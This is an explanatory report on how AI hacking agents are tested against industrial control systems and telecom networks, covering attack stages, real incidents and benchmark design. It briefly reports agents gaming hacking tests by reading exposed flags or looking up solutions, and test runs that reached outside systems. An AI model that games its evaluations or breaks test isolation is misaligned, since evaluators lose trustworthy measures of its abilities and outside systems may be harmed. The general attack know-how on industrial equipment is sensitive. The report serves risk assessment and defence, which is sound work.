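# AI hacking of critical infrastructure: what evaluations show for telecom networks and industrial control systems

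## What are the systems under test, and what does an AI hacking agent do?

AI hacking of critical infrastructure is the use of AI systems to break into, and possibly disrupt, the computers behind essential services such as water, electricity and phone networks. Most of these AI systems are agents, which are language models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that pursue a goal by running commands and reading the results over many steps. Researchers, companies and government bodies test agents on puzzles, simulated networks and laboratory equipment, and these tests provide much of the public evidence about the danger. Interpreting a score requires knowing what the target was and what the agent had to do to it. The targets here are industrial control systems and telecom networks, which are built quite differently.

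### A water plant, from sensor to office

Operational technology (OT) means computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to information technology (IT), which is ordinary office computing. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard American reference, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes even a building's heating controls and door-badge readers in its definition of OT. An industrial control system (ICS) is a kind of OT made up of the controllers, operator screens and software that run a physical process such as water treatment.

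A plant can use a control loop to keep the chlorine in its water within a narrow band. A sensor measures the concentration and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or switches. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and sends a correction to a dosing pump. The sensor then measures again, and the cycle repeats. A plant contains many of these loops, and each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, usually without human intervention.

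Operators monitor the process and change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. The same local network typically includes a database of past readings and a workstation that engineers use to reprogram the PLCs. If the utility also runs pumping stations across a county, a control center collects their readings by radio, phone line or fiber, perhaps every few seconds, and sends back new set points.

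The office network carries email, billing and maintenance records. It used to be largely separate from the plant's control network, but many modern systems connect the two so that managers can see production figures and engineers can fix a distant pump remotely. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a buffer zone with firewalls between them, so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other. Refineries, chemical works and other hazardous sites often also have a safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from everything else, though some newer products link it to the control system.

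All this equipment is meant to run safely and continuously. Office IT departments worry chiefly about who can read or alter their data, but a wrong command to a PLC can open a valve, which may injure people, cause pollution or wreck machinery. False readings can also do harm by leading operators to take the wrong action. One reason these systems are hard to protect is that operators often can't restart a machine when a process runs around the clock, and owners may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead.

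### A mobile network, from phone to foreign operator

A phone network has a comparable chain. *Chapter 3* of an online textbook on 5G networks divides a cellular network into two parts, the radio access network and the mobile core, joined by a wired network. The radio access network consists of base stations (the masts and their electronics) that exchange radio signals with phones. The mobile core identifies subscribers and routes their traffic. One core might serve a metropolitan area through dozens or even hundreds of masts.

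When someone switches on a phone, it contacts a nearby base station, which forwards the request to the core. The phone's SIM card identifies the subscriber and holds a secret key, which the core uses to check that the phone is genuine. If the check succeeds, the core tells the base station to set up an encrypted channel and open a path to the internet. The core then tracks which base station is serving the phone so that it can deliver calls, and it meters usage for billing. A core therefore holds subscriber records, the data used to check identities and a current record of roughly where each phone is.

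The 5G core is largely a collection of software services that find and call one another over a network (Mademann, 2017, *System architecture milestone of 5G Phase 1 is achieved*). Mademann chaired the architecture group at 3GPP, which writes mobile standards. Operators also rely on each other when a customer travels abroad. The visited network manages the phone's connection but depends on the home operator for subscription details and authentication. The 5G design places security proxies at the border between operators to protect these exchanges.

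The obvious harms from hacking a telecom network are exposed data, tracked subscribers and lost service, but it can also cause physical damage indirectly, because industrial sites depend on communications. Stouffer and colleagues illustrate how failures cascade with a case that involves no attacker. The microwave links of a power grid's control system fail, operators lose sight of part of the grid, a large generating unit goes offline, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that affects water treatment and pipelines.

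### The two stages of an industrial attack

An attacker who wants to harm a plant through its computers has to get in and then has to know what to do there. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), written for the security training organization SANS, divides industrial attacks into these two stages. It adapts a model that analysts at the defense company Lockheed Martin developed for office networks.

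Stage 1 looks like espionage, and in any other company it would count as an ordinary breach. The intruder studies the target, gains initial access, sets up a way to return, and moves through the network toward the control systems, collecting information about the plant along the way. Many intrusions stop here because spying is often worth more to the intruder than sabotage. The intruder can also carry out Stage 1 through a supplier, and may be able to skip most of it if the operator has connected control equipment directly to the internet.

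In Stage 2, the attacker develops a capability to target the process at one particular installation, tests it on similar equipment, and only then uses it. Assante and Lee argue that this is the hard part, because each site has its own layout, process and safety design. They expect a considerable delay between the stages while the attacker does this work, most of it away from the plant, where the defenders can't see it.

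The difficulty of Stage 2 depends on the attacker's aim. Disrupting a control system is far easier than steering the process to a chosen result, and steering it repeatably is harder still. A Stage 1 intruder may also cause an outage accidentally, because control equipment can be so delicate that probing the network to see what is on it interrupts communications. This possibility seems more relevant with AI agents, which can try many things quickly. A test that scores only whether the agent reached its goal would not record such an outage.

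Assante and Lee were writing about human attackers, well before language models could hack, but their division applies regardless of who does the work. It lets us ask a fairly specific question about AI, which is whether it mostly speeds up the break-in or also supplies the engineering knowledge that attackers have needed time to acquire for the second stage.

### Model, harness and token budget

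On its own, a language model only takes in text and puts out text. It can produce a request to run a command, but other software, called the harness, has to carry the request out. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that calls the model, handles its use of tools and decides when to stop. A model running in a harness is an agent. Some writers use a separate word, scaffold, for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms.

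*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes how an agent works in a test built around the digital substations of power grids. The model chooses a tool, the harness runs it in the test environment, and the output goes into the agent's memory before the model chooses again. The run ends when the agent submits an answer, time runs out, or the accumulated text exceeds a fixed limit.

The harness can matter about as much as the choice of model. Keppler and colleagues ran the same five models with and without a set of tools made for substation equipment. The tools raised the overall success rate by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. A score therefore describes a model and harness together, and careful testers report both. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of attacks on simulated networks, lists systems such as Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, naming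 the harness first. The testers used Claude Code for models that had no harness of their own, though it may not have suited those models.

Every test also limits how much work the agent can do. *AgentCyberRange* allows 150 steps for attacks on web applications and 500 for the longer task of moving between internal machines, with a two-hour cutoff. More often the limit is a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent rereads much of its history as it works, so long tasks use up tokens fast.

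A low token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caps its set of short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the cap and a deliberately simple harness understate what models can do. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and it also solved the sixth every time when the cap was removed. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for its larger simulated networks and expects that scores would probably keep rising beyond that. A failed run is therefore evidence about the combination of model, harness and budget, and an attacker with more money can change at least the harness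 and the budget.

### Five abilities that news reports run together

"AI hacks power grid" could describe several different achievements. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code, or a working series of actions, that uses one. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists yet. The table separates five abilities and lists the kinds of evidence relevant to each.

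| Ability | What it takes | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerability | Recognizing a usable flaw in software or a device | Hacking puzzles; AI searches for flaws in telecom software |
| Writing an exploit | Turning a flaw into something that works | Hacking puzzles; trials on industrial devices |
| Moving through a network | Getting from a first foothold to the machines that matter | Simulated networks; reports of real intrusions |
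| Understanding the physical process | Knowing what the equipment does and what each value governs | Tests on industrial protocols and files; OT security contests |
| Causing a chosen physical effect | Making a plant do one particular thing, reliably, in spite of its safeguards | Simulated and laboratory plants; reports of real attacks |

The first three belong mainly to Stage 1 and the last two to Stage 2, although an attacker may need an exploit in either stage. Not every attack requires all five. For example, an intruder with a stolen password can get into a network without finding a flaw. Telecom targets involve no physical process, but an intruder still has to understand how the specialized parts of a core network fit together, which is a similar kind of knowledge.

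A test with an industrial target does not always measure an agent's skill with industrial systems. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated network with an industrial target, and the model did not complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the run gave little evidence of its skill with the industrial part. The following month AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed all of Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the testers had supplied initial access, and nobody was defending the network.

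Skill at industrial analysis does not show that an agent can attack a plant. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports how the researchers' own agent performed in a 48-hour contest run by the industrial security company Dragos. The agent solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth among more than 1,000 teams, even though it stopped halfway through. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave occasional hints. The result is strong and is relevant to specialist knowledge, but the challenges were largely a defender's daily work, such as reading event logs, dissecting malicious programs and interpreting recorded industrial traffic. None required the agent to break into a plant and affect its operation.

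Keppler and colleagues' test comes closer to the last row of the table, because 21 of its 81 tasks connect the agent to a live simulated device. When a task requires the agent to change something on the device, the testers score it by checking the device's recorded state rather than the agent's account of what it did. Without the specialist tools, most of the models did far worse on these live tasks than on tasks that involved reading files or recorded traffic. Success on a live task shows that an agent can issue a valid command and that the device will accept it. Because the test has no power grid behind the device, it can't show what would happen next in a real substation, with other equipment responding and operators watching.

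## Why are industrial and telecom systems hard to protect?

Most of the weaknesses in industrial plants and phone networks are old and well known. They persist because fixing them costs money, interrupts service or depends on a manufacturer that may no longer support the product. Human attackers have exploited these weaknesses for years, and their record is the natural baseline for judging AI because it shows roughly how far people usually get without AI.

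### Old equipment that obeys any command

Control equipment is expensive and durable, so owners have little reason to replace it while it works, and some of it stays in service for decades. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan halted four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the railway's radio system. The system had reportedly run for 19 years, apparently with no change to its security settings, according to *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial research team of the Russian security company Kaspersky.

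The protocols, the agreed formats in which controllers and operator screens exchange readings and commands, are also old. Engineers designed many common ones for closed networks, where they could assume that any machine able to send a message belonged there, so a controller using one of these protocols doesn't check who sent a command. Secure versions of some protocols exist, but switching to them can mean replacing the equipment at both ends. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* points out that sending a controller a command that changes one of its values has been easy for years.

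Security flaws are also slow to fix. An update may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, and sometimes the manufacturer offers none. In *Launched: 9th Annual Dragos OT Cybersecurity Year in Review*, Dragos reports that about a quarter of the security notices it studied in 2025 included neither a fix nor a workaround. In several incidents, Dragos told manufacturers about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning.

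Unpatched flaws may matter less than this suggests. Dragos judged that only about 3 percent of the year's vulnerabilities needed immediate action, and that 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection. If a controller obeys any command that reaches it, an intruder on the same network doesn't need a software flaw. So an AI system that finds new flaws in such controllers adds less danger than the number of flaws might suggest.

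### More and more ways in

Industrial equipment often accepts commands without verifying who sent them, so a plant's security depends largely on who can reach that equipment. Manufacturers and engineering firms maintain machines remotely because sending a technician to every pumping station is expensive. The SANS Institute warns in *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* that one compromised supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of plant owners, who inherit a risk they don't fully control. Stolen remote-access credentials featured in 73 percent of all incidents Dragos has investigated, though the figure doesn't separate suppliers' logins from those of plant staff.

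Some owners connect equipment directly to the internet. American agencies warned in April 2026 that hackers were tampering with exposed devices in the energy, water and local government sectors. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that several of these attacks disrupted operations and cost the victims money. Intruders changed the fuel levels displayed to staff at American gas stations, where the tank gauges were online without a password.

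Links to office networks are a third route. Dragos found poor separation between office and control networks in 81 percent of its assessments. Ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, benefit most from this. Dragos (2026) counted 119 such groups, which hit about 3,300 industrial organizations in 2025, and considers them the most damaging threat to industry. They seldom need to touch a PLC, because encrypting the servers behind the operator screens stops staff from seeing or controlling the process, even though the machinery still works. New equipment adds more connections. In *Electric Grid Cybersecurity*, Dragos describes how utilities are adopting grid batteries and cloud-based control platforms that depend on software and remote access.

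Dragos sells protection for industrial networks, and its percentages come from organizations that sought its help. Companies that pay for an assessment may be more careful than average, while those that call for emergency help may be less careful. The figures suggest that these problems are common, but they may not give accurate rates for industry as a whole.

Small operators are the least able to protect their systems. Water utilities are typically small and have modest budgets, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT, and wind and solar sites run on tight margins. Many of those sites are also too small to be covered by security rules written for large power stations, according to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*. In the United States, a coalition of states and water associations persuaded a federal appeals court in 2023 to block mandatory cybersecurity audits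 of water utilities. Kaspersky ICS CERT calls the later series of incidents at these utilities the logical result, but it doesn't show that audits would have prevented them.

Many operators would not notice an intruder. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10 percent of the world's OT networks have security monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. In 30 percent of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the response began when staff noticed equipment behaving oddly.

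### Why phone networks trusted their own messages

Phone networks exchange control messages, known as signaling, to find a phone, connect a call or approve service abroad. Signaling System 7 (SS7), which older networks use, was designed when a fairly small number of phone companies ran all the equipment, so its designers could assume that any message on the network came from a legitimate operator. Many more companies now have connections, and anyone who rents or breaks into one can send messages that other networks may treat as legitimate.

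The US government has known this since at least June 2022, when a report commissioned by CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, found "major structural vulnerabilities" that left the country's networks open to compromise from anywhere in the world. CISA withheld the report for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The privacy group EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in late 2026. The report covers both SS7 and Diameter, the protocol that 4G networks use for much of the same work.

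The old assumption was once partly justified because core functions ran on specialized machines in the operator's own buildings, and few outsiders could get one to study. A 5G core's software services can run on ordinary servers, and they use many of the same techniques as online services in other industries. An intruder who takes over one server may therefore already be able to communicate with the core, using skills learned elsewhere. Anyone can also download and inspect free versions of core software, which helps explain how AI systems found flaws in mobile cores.

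The move to software also has advantages. An operator can replace a program more easily than a cabinet of hardware, and the 5G standards include ways for services to check each other's identity. But most operators run new and old systems side by side, so the older equipment remains a concern.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, told its members' chief executives in its *CEO Briefing* that many vendors can't supply updates for legacy systems. Operators must either shield these systems in some other way or move their functions elsewhere. Even when an update exists, installing it on fixed parts of the network can disrupt service unacceptably. Operators aim to install fixes in the 24 to 72 hours between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. GSMA expects AI to shorten that window so much that operators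 would have to respond within minutes, which most can't do.

Operators also have to wait for their vendors to write fixes. GSMA complains that Anthropic left operators and vendors out of Project Glasswing, which gave selected American technology companies access to the model for defensive work. GSMA has an interest in getting that access, and it gives no figures for how much equipment can no longer be updated. But its concern about slow repairs is consistent with the best-known telecom intrusions of recent years.

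### What human attackers have done

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, broke into at least nine large American telecom and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T. It targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The FBI told at least 600 organizations that the group was interested in their systems and counted about 80 targeted countries, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

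The NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries report in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) that Chinese state-sponsored intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use any zero-days. The group moved from one network into others through trusted links between providers. T-Mobile describes an attempt of this kind in which the intruders came through a connected fixed-line provider and posed as a trusted router. The company says it stopped them before they reached customers' calls or messages, but TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) cautions that outsiders can't verify this from the details T-Mobile has released.

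SS7 played a smaller part than the 2022 warning might suggest. A former official told Gallagher that the group used it for some early reconnaissance, and a second former official agreed that it was not how the group got in. Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said in a February 2026 speech that "it is still the most basic vulnerabilities that provide entry points." He also warned that the threat had not ended, as CyberScoop reported in *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'* (2026).

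A well-funded group could therefore spy on phone networks around the world without AI and, as far as investigators know, without any secret flaws. The agencies admit, though, that they often don't know how the intruders first got in. If known flaws are enough, AI may contribute to telecom espionage mainly by letting more groups do it and by making it faster.

Attackers who wanted to disrupt services have achieved less. Dragos tracks 26 groups that threaten industrial systems, 11 of them active in 2025. One is Electrum, which Dragos links to power outages in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In May 2025 Electrum attacked eight Ukrainian internet providers, and Dragos confirmed outages, including one that lasted four hours.

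On December 29, 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national incident response team. The attackers damaged control devices, and the grid operator lost contact with the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. The security firm Dragos attributes the operation with moderate confidence to a group called Electrum, while CERT Polska points to a different group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Hacker News (2026).

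Another attack from the same day became public only in August 2026. At a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff first blamed a contractor doing maintenance work. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* credits the operators with a quick recovery from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The attackers had spent about a week studying the plant's network, which was long enough to learn how to stop the equipment.

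### Why a break-in rarely becomes a disaster

Much of the protection that industrial plants have comes from the differences between them rather than from computer security, because what an attacker learns at one site may be useless at the next. In January 2026, Dragos judged that the attackers in Poland could have caused greater effects with the access they gained if they had known the individual sites better or had reached many more of them at once.

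People can also take over from computers. When ransomware hit the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, staff ran it by hand for about 16 hours until a replacement server was ready, and the city says the water stayed safe. In Sweden, a 2025 attack on a thermal power plant's control systems failed because of the plant's built-in protection, according to the country's civil defense minister.

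Neither kind of protection is complete. Wind and solar companies often install the same configuration at many sites, and Dragos warns that this makes attacks repeatable. Protective systems prevent accidents by stopping operations, so an attacker who only wants an interruption can sometimes trigger them deliberately. The false alarm in Taiwan triggered the trains' emergency brakes.

Telecom networks benefit less from these barriers. They follow common international standards, so much of what an attacker learns about one network applies to others, and operators can't route millions of calls by hand if automated systems fail. An intruder who wants to read messages or track people also has no reason to disrupt anything, so the difficulty of causing physical damage protects mainly industrial plants.

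### Know-how as the scarce ingredient

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) reviews published research on attacks against industrial companies. It covers roughly forty incidents by Help Net Security's count, most of them ordinary phishing, hidden backdoors and ransomware. The Kaspersky researchers describe many of the attempts on industrial equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy."

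An attack on an Israeli food producer was the main exception. The intruder misused the refrigeration controls and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The Kaspersky researchers were surprised by how well the attackers understood industrial refrigeration. By contrast, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants deleted itself because of a programming error before it could do anything. Its developers had finished the code for spreading the program but not the code for operating a valve.

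The review also covers fast16, a newly discovered sabotage program from 2005 that quietly falsified the results of engineering simulations, including models of nuclear explosions. Whoever wrote it must have understood weapons physics. Help Net Security concludes from these cases that knowledge of the machinery separates the attacks that cause real damage from those that don't, which is a stronger claim than the Kaspersky researchers make themselves.

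The conclusion is plausible and agrees with what Assante and Lee argued in 2015, but the evidence is thin. Only a handful of the forty incidents reached any machinery. The reasoning is also partly circular, because analysts infer that attackers understood a machine from their success in breaking it. An intruder who broke a machine by changing settings at random might look like an expert.

Attackers also don't need know-how for many costly attacks. Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector* quotes Evgeny Goncharov, head of Kaspersky ICS CERT, as saying that attackers are discovering that going after industrial OT "is not rocket science." He was talking about costly factory shutdowns, which ransomware alone can cause. Attackers who want to wreck equipment or hurt people face the highest barrier.

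State-backed groups are already trying to learn how particular industrial systems work. In 2025 a group that Dragos calls Voltzite took configuration files and alarm data from engineers' workstations at American pipeline operations, and investigated what conditions would make a process shut down. Dragos counts this as Stage 2 activity in Assante and Lee's model (Lee is now Dragos's chief executive). Another group, Kamacite, scanned American industrial devices reachable from the internet between March and July 2025, apparently to work out how whole control loops fit together. Dragos found no sign that it broke into any of them.

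Most criminals and activists have neither the time nor the engineers for such preparation. Kaspersky's researchers expect AI to make up for both soon. They point out that industrial companies increasingly ask public models for help with OT problems, and they believe these models are accumulating expertise that attackers will one day use. A model learns from those conversations only if its developer trains on them, but it could learn a good deal from textbooks, manuals and technical standards anyway. At least one intruder has already asked a model for help reaching a water utility's control systems, though the attempt failed.

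A model may well have learned in training the general engineering an attacker needs, such as what conditions would destroy a compressor. The attacker also needs information specific to the plant: its drawings, set points, alarm limits and safeguards. The attacker would have to steal that information, and the model would then have to interpret it correctly.

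## How is the hacking ability of an AI agent measured?

Testers measure a model's knowledge and its ability to act separately, because a model may know what would wreck a compressor but be unable to reach one over a network. From least to most realistic, their methods include exam questions, puzzles, simulated networks, tests on real equipment and studies of actual attacks. More realistic tests cost more to build and take longer to run, so the evidence closest to a real attack usually comes from the fewest attempts.

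### Questions and puzzles

The simplest test is an exam, in which the score is the share of security questions the model answers correctly. Many evaluations took this form in 2023, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the institute's own tests. An exam can't show whether a model can use what it knows. CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 test items, includes both knowledge questions and attack exercises. Its developers reported in 2025 that security knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend, as Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*

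A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained puzzle in which the agent must find and submit a hidden string, called the flag. Software can check the answer, so testers can run hundreds of attempts with little effort. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its set of 96 short hacking tasks, which AISI sorts by the experience a person would need. The easiest need a technical background but little security training, and the hardest need ten years or more in the field. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time a year later.

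Puzzles leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. Ghanem points out that most CTFs involve a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with few false trails and hardly any security monitoring. They also leave out mapping a large network, because human players would find it boring. AI may differ most from people at this task.

A correct flag doesn't prove that the agent carried out the attack. Milner and colleagues reviewed 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 published challenges. For 62 to 87 percent of the correct flags, depending on the benchmark, they found a working attack in the run's record before the flag appeared. In other cases the agent had read an exposed flag, looked up a solution or reached the answer by reasoning alone. Counting only the demonstrated attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percent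 and changed their ranking.

Models found some of the remaining flags without cheating. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, and judged that the model had worked out 115 and remembered 9 from training. But models' scores on published challenges do seem to overstate their ability. In *CTFusion*, another 2026 study that Milner and colleagues cite, agents solved 14.4 percent of a reused set of puzzles and 6.3 percent of the puzzles in live competitions, although the live puzzles may also have been harder.

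### Flaws in real software

Some benchmarks use flaws previously found in real programs instead of invented puzzles. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes what each one counts as success. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of one of 1,507 past flaws and must make the program crash. The crash counts only if the repaired version does not crash on the same input, which is meant to show that the model used the intended flaw.

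ExploitGym requires the model to go further and make the target run code of the attacker's choosing, which is the most serious outcome, but the testers turn off the target's standard protections. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of its 898 flaws allow this, so a perfect hacker would score about 65 percent. ExploitBench leaves the protections on and uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It gives points for 16 capabilities on the way to full control.

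All three benchmarks tell the model about the flaw in advance, so they measure exploit writing much better than discovery. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no test of finding flaws in source code that still left the best models much room to improve. The alternative is to count real discoveries. At 21 large organizations, the number of newly published serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

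This increase is hard to interpret because Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search, so a count of discoveries is a poor measure of a model's skill unless it comes with a figure for the effort spent. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

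Exploit benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can reach the vulnerable program. The targets in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are a browser engine, an operating system and ordinary applications, which are very different from a PLC or a mobile core.

### Simulated networks, real equipment and real attacks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole multi-step attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent succeeds fully if it takes over the network. On an industrial range, the builders may imitate a controller and check whether the agent affected it.

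Most of AISI's published range results come from networks with no defenders, where the agent starts with initial access and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. When an agent stalls, AISI can't tell from its progress alone whether the agent lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than its short tasks when it compares models.

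AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, is harder. Despite its name, it imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took longer than the five hours in that title, at 15.4 hours, and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

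Zorz also lists the test's limits. Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. When a range has no planted attack route, its builders can't be sure in advance how hard it is to hack, and an accidental weakness can make it easier than it looks.

Testers can make an evaluation more realistic by using a copy of a working system. In one experiment, AISI tested several models on a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defenses and detection as the live version. A model succeeded if it found something worth fixing, and every model did. This is good evidence about one organization, but it doesn't show how the models would perform against another.

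In a laboratory with real industrial equipment, success can be a physical change, such as a valve moving or a pump stopping. Testers can also see problems that may not appear in a simulation, such as a controller crashing when an agent probes it. But a laboratory has only a few devices, usually ones the testers chose, and no public service depends on them. Tests there can't show whether the agent would find its way around an unfamiliar plant or whether operators would step in.

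Real attacks are the most realistic evidence of hacking ability, but the least controlled. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of them using new kinds of weakness. Such reports show that someone used AI against a working system. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody counts the attempts that failed or went unnoticed. Investigators also often don't know which model the attacker used or how much a person helped.

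A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence that models can't hack. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By then, models had been capable of multi-step intrusions in tests for months.

### Full completion and partial credit

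Testers can score a long attack as solved or unsolved, or they can give credit for each step. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. If AISI had counted only completions, Opus 4.6 would have received the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

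Partial credit is especially useful when most agents fail. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten puzzles. No agent captured a final flag in their preliminary runs, so they divided each puzzle into checkpoints. The best model completed 35 percent of the checkpoints on average. They had excluded expensive models, so this figure doesn't measure what the best AI could do in 2026.

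The drawback of giving credit for partial progress is that early steps are often the easy ones. In a joint assessment with AISI, its British counterpart, the American government's CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but did not gain full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. An average also doesn't show how often an agent completes every step. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6, but finished one run in ten.

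To set checkpoints, testers also need to know the route in advance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from published solutions, and each of their puzzles had only one path. An agent that finds a different route through a network like Zero Energy may never pass the expected checkpoints.

Evaluators also choose how many tries to allow. OpenAI reports whether a model solves each of its 15 ranges at least once in 16 attempts, according to Epoch AI. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts would pass such a test about 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). For an attacker who would be caught after a single failure, the 10 percent figure is more relevant than the 81 percent, which assumes the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

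### Budgets, safeguards and isolation

The token budget can change a score as much as the scoring rule. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling.

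The average run at 50 million tokens cost around $10, and none cost more than $60, but a whole evaluation is expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several repeats of each. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. For example, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If three in ten runs at that price succeeded, each success would cost about $283. Raising the token budget lowers the cost per success at first, because more runs succeed, but later raises it, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

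Evaluators often disable a model's safeguards, which are the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests and the filters that block them. Otherwise, a refusal would count as a failure even if the model could do the task. CAISI disabled the safeguards on American closed models for this reason. The scores estimate the most a model can do, which matters to governments because safeguards can fail and because other developers may release equally capable models without them. They don't measure what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do.

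Some cyber tests in 2026 affected outside systems, including 10 of 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*, so isolation is now part of test design. AISI is adding stricter network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues kept the attacking machine and its target on a private network, filtered known solutions out of the agent's web searches and restored both machines after every attempt. Isolation makes tests less realistic, because a real attacker can download tools and look things up freely. AISI had allowed internet access for that reason.

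### How long a task can an agent finish?

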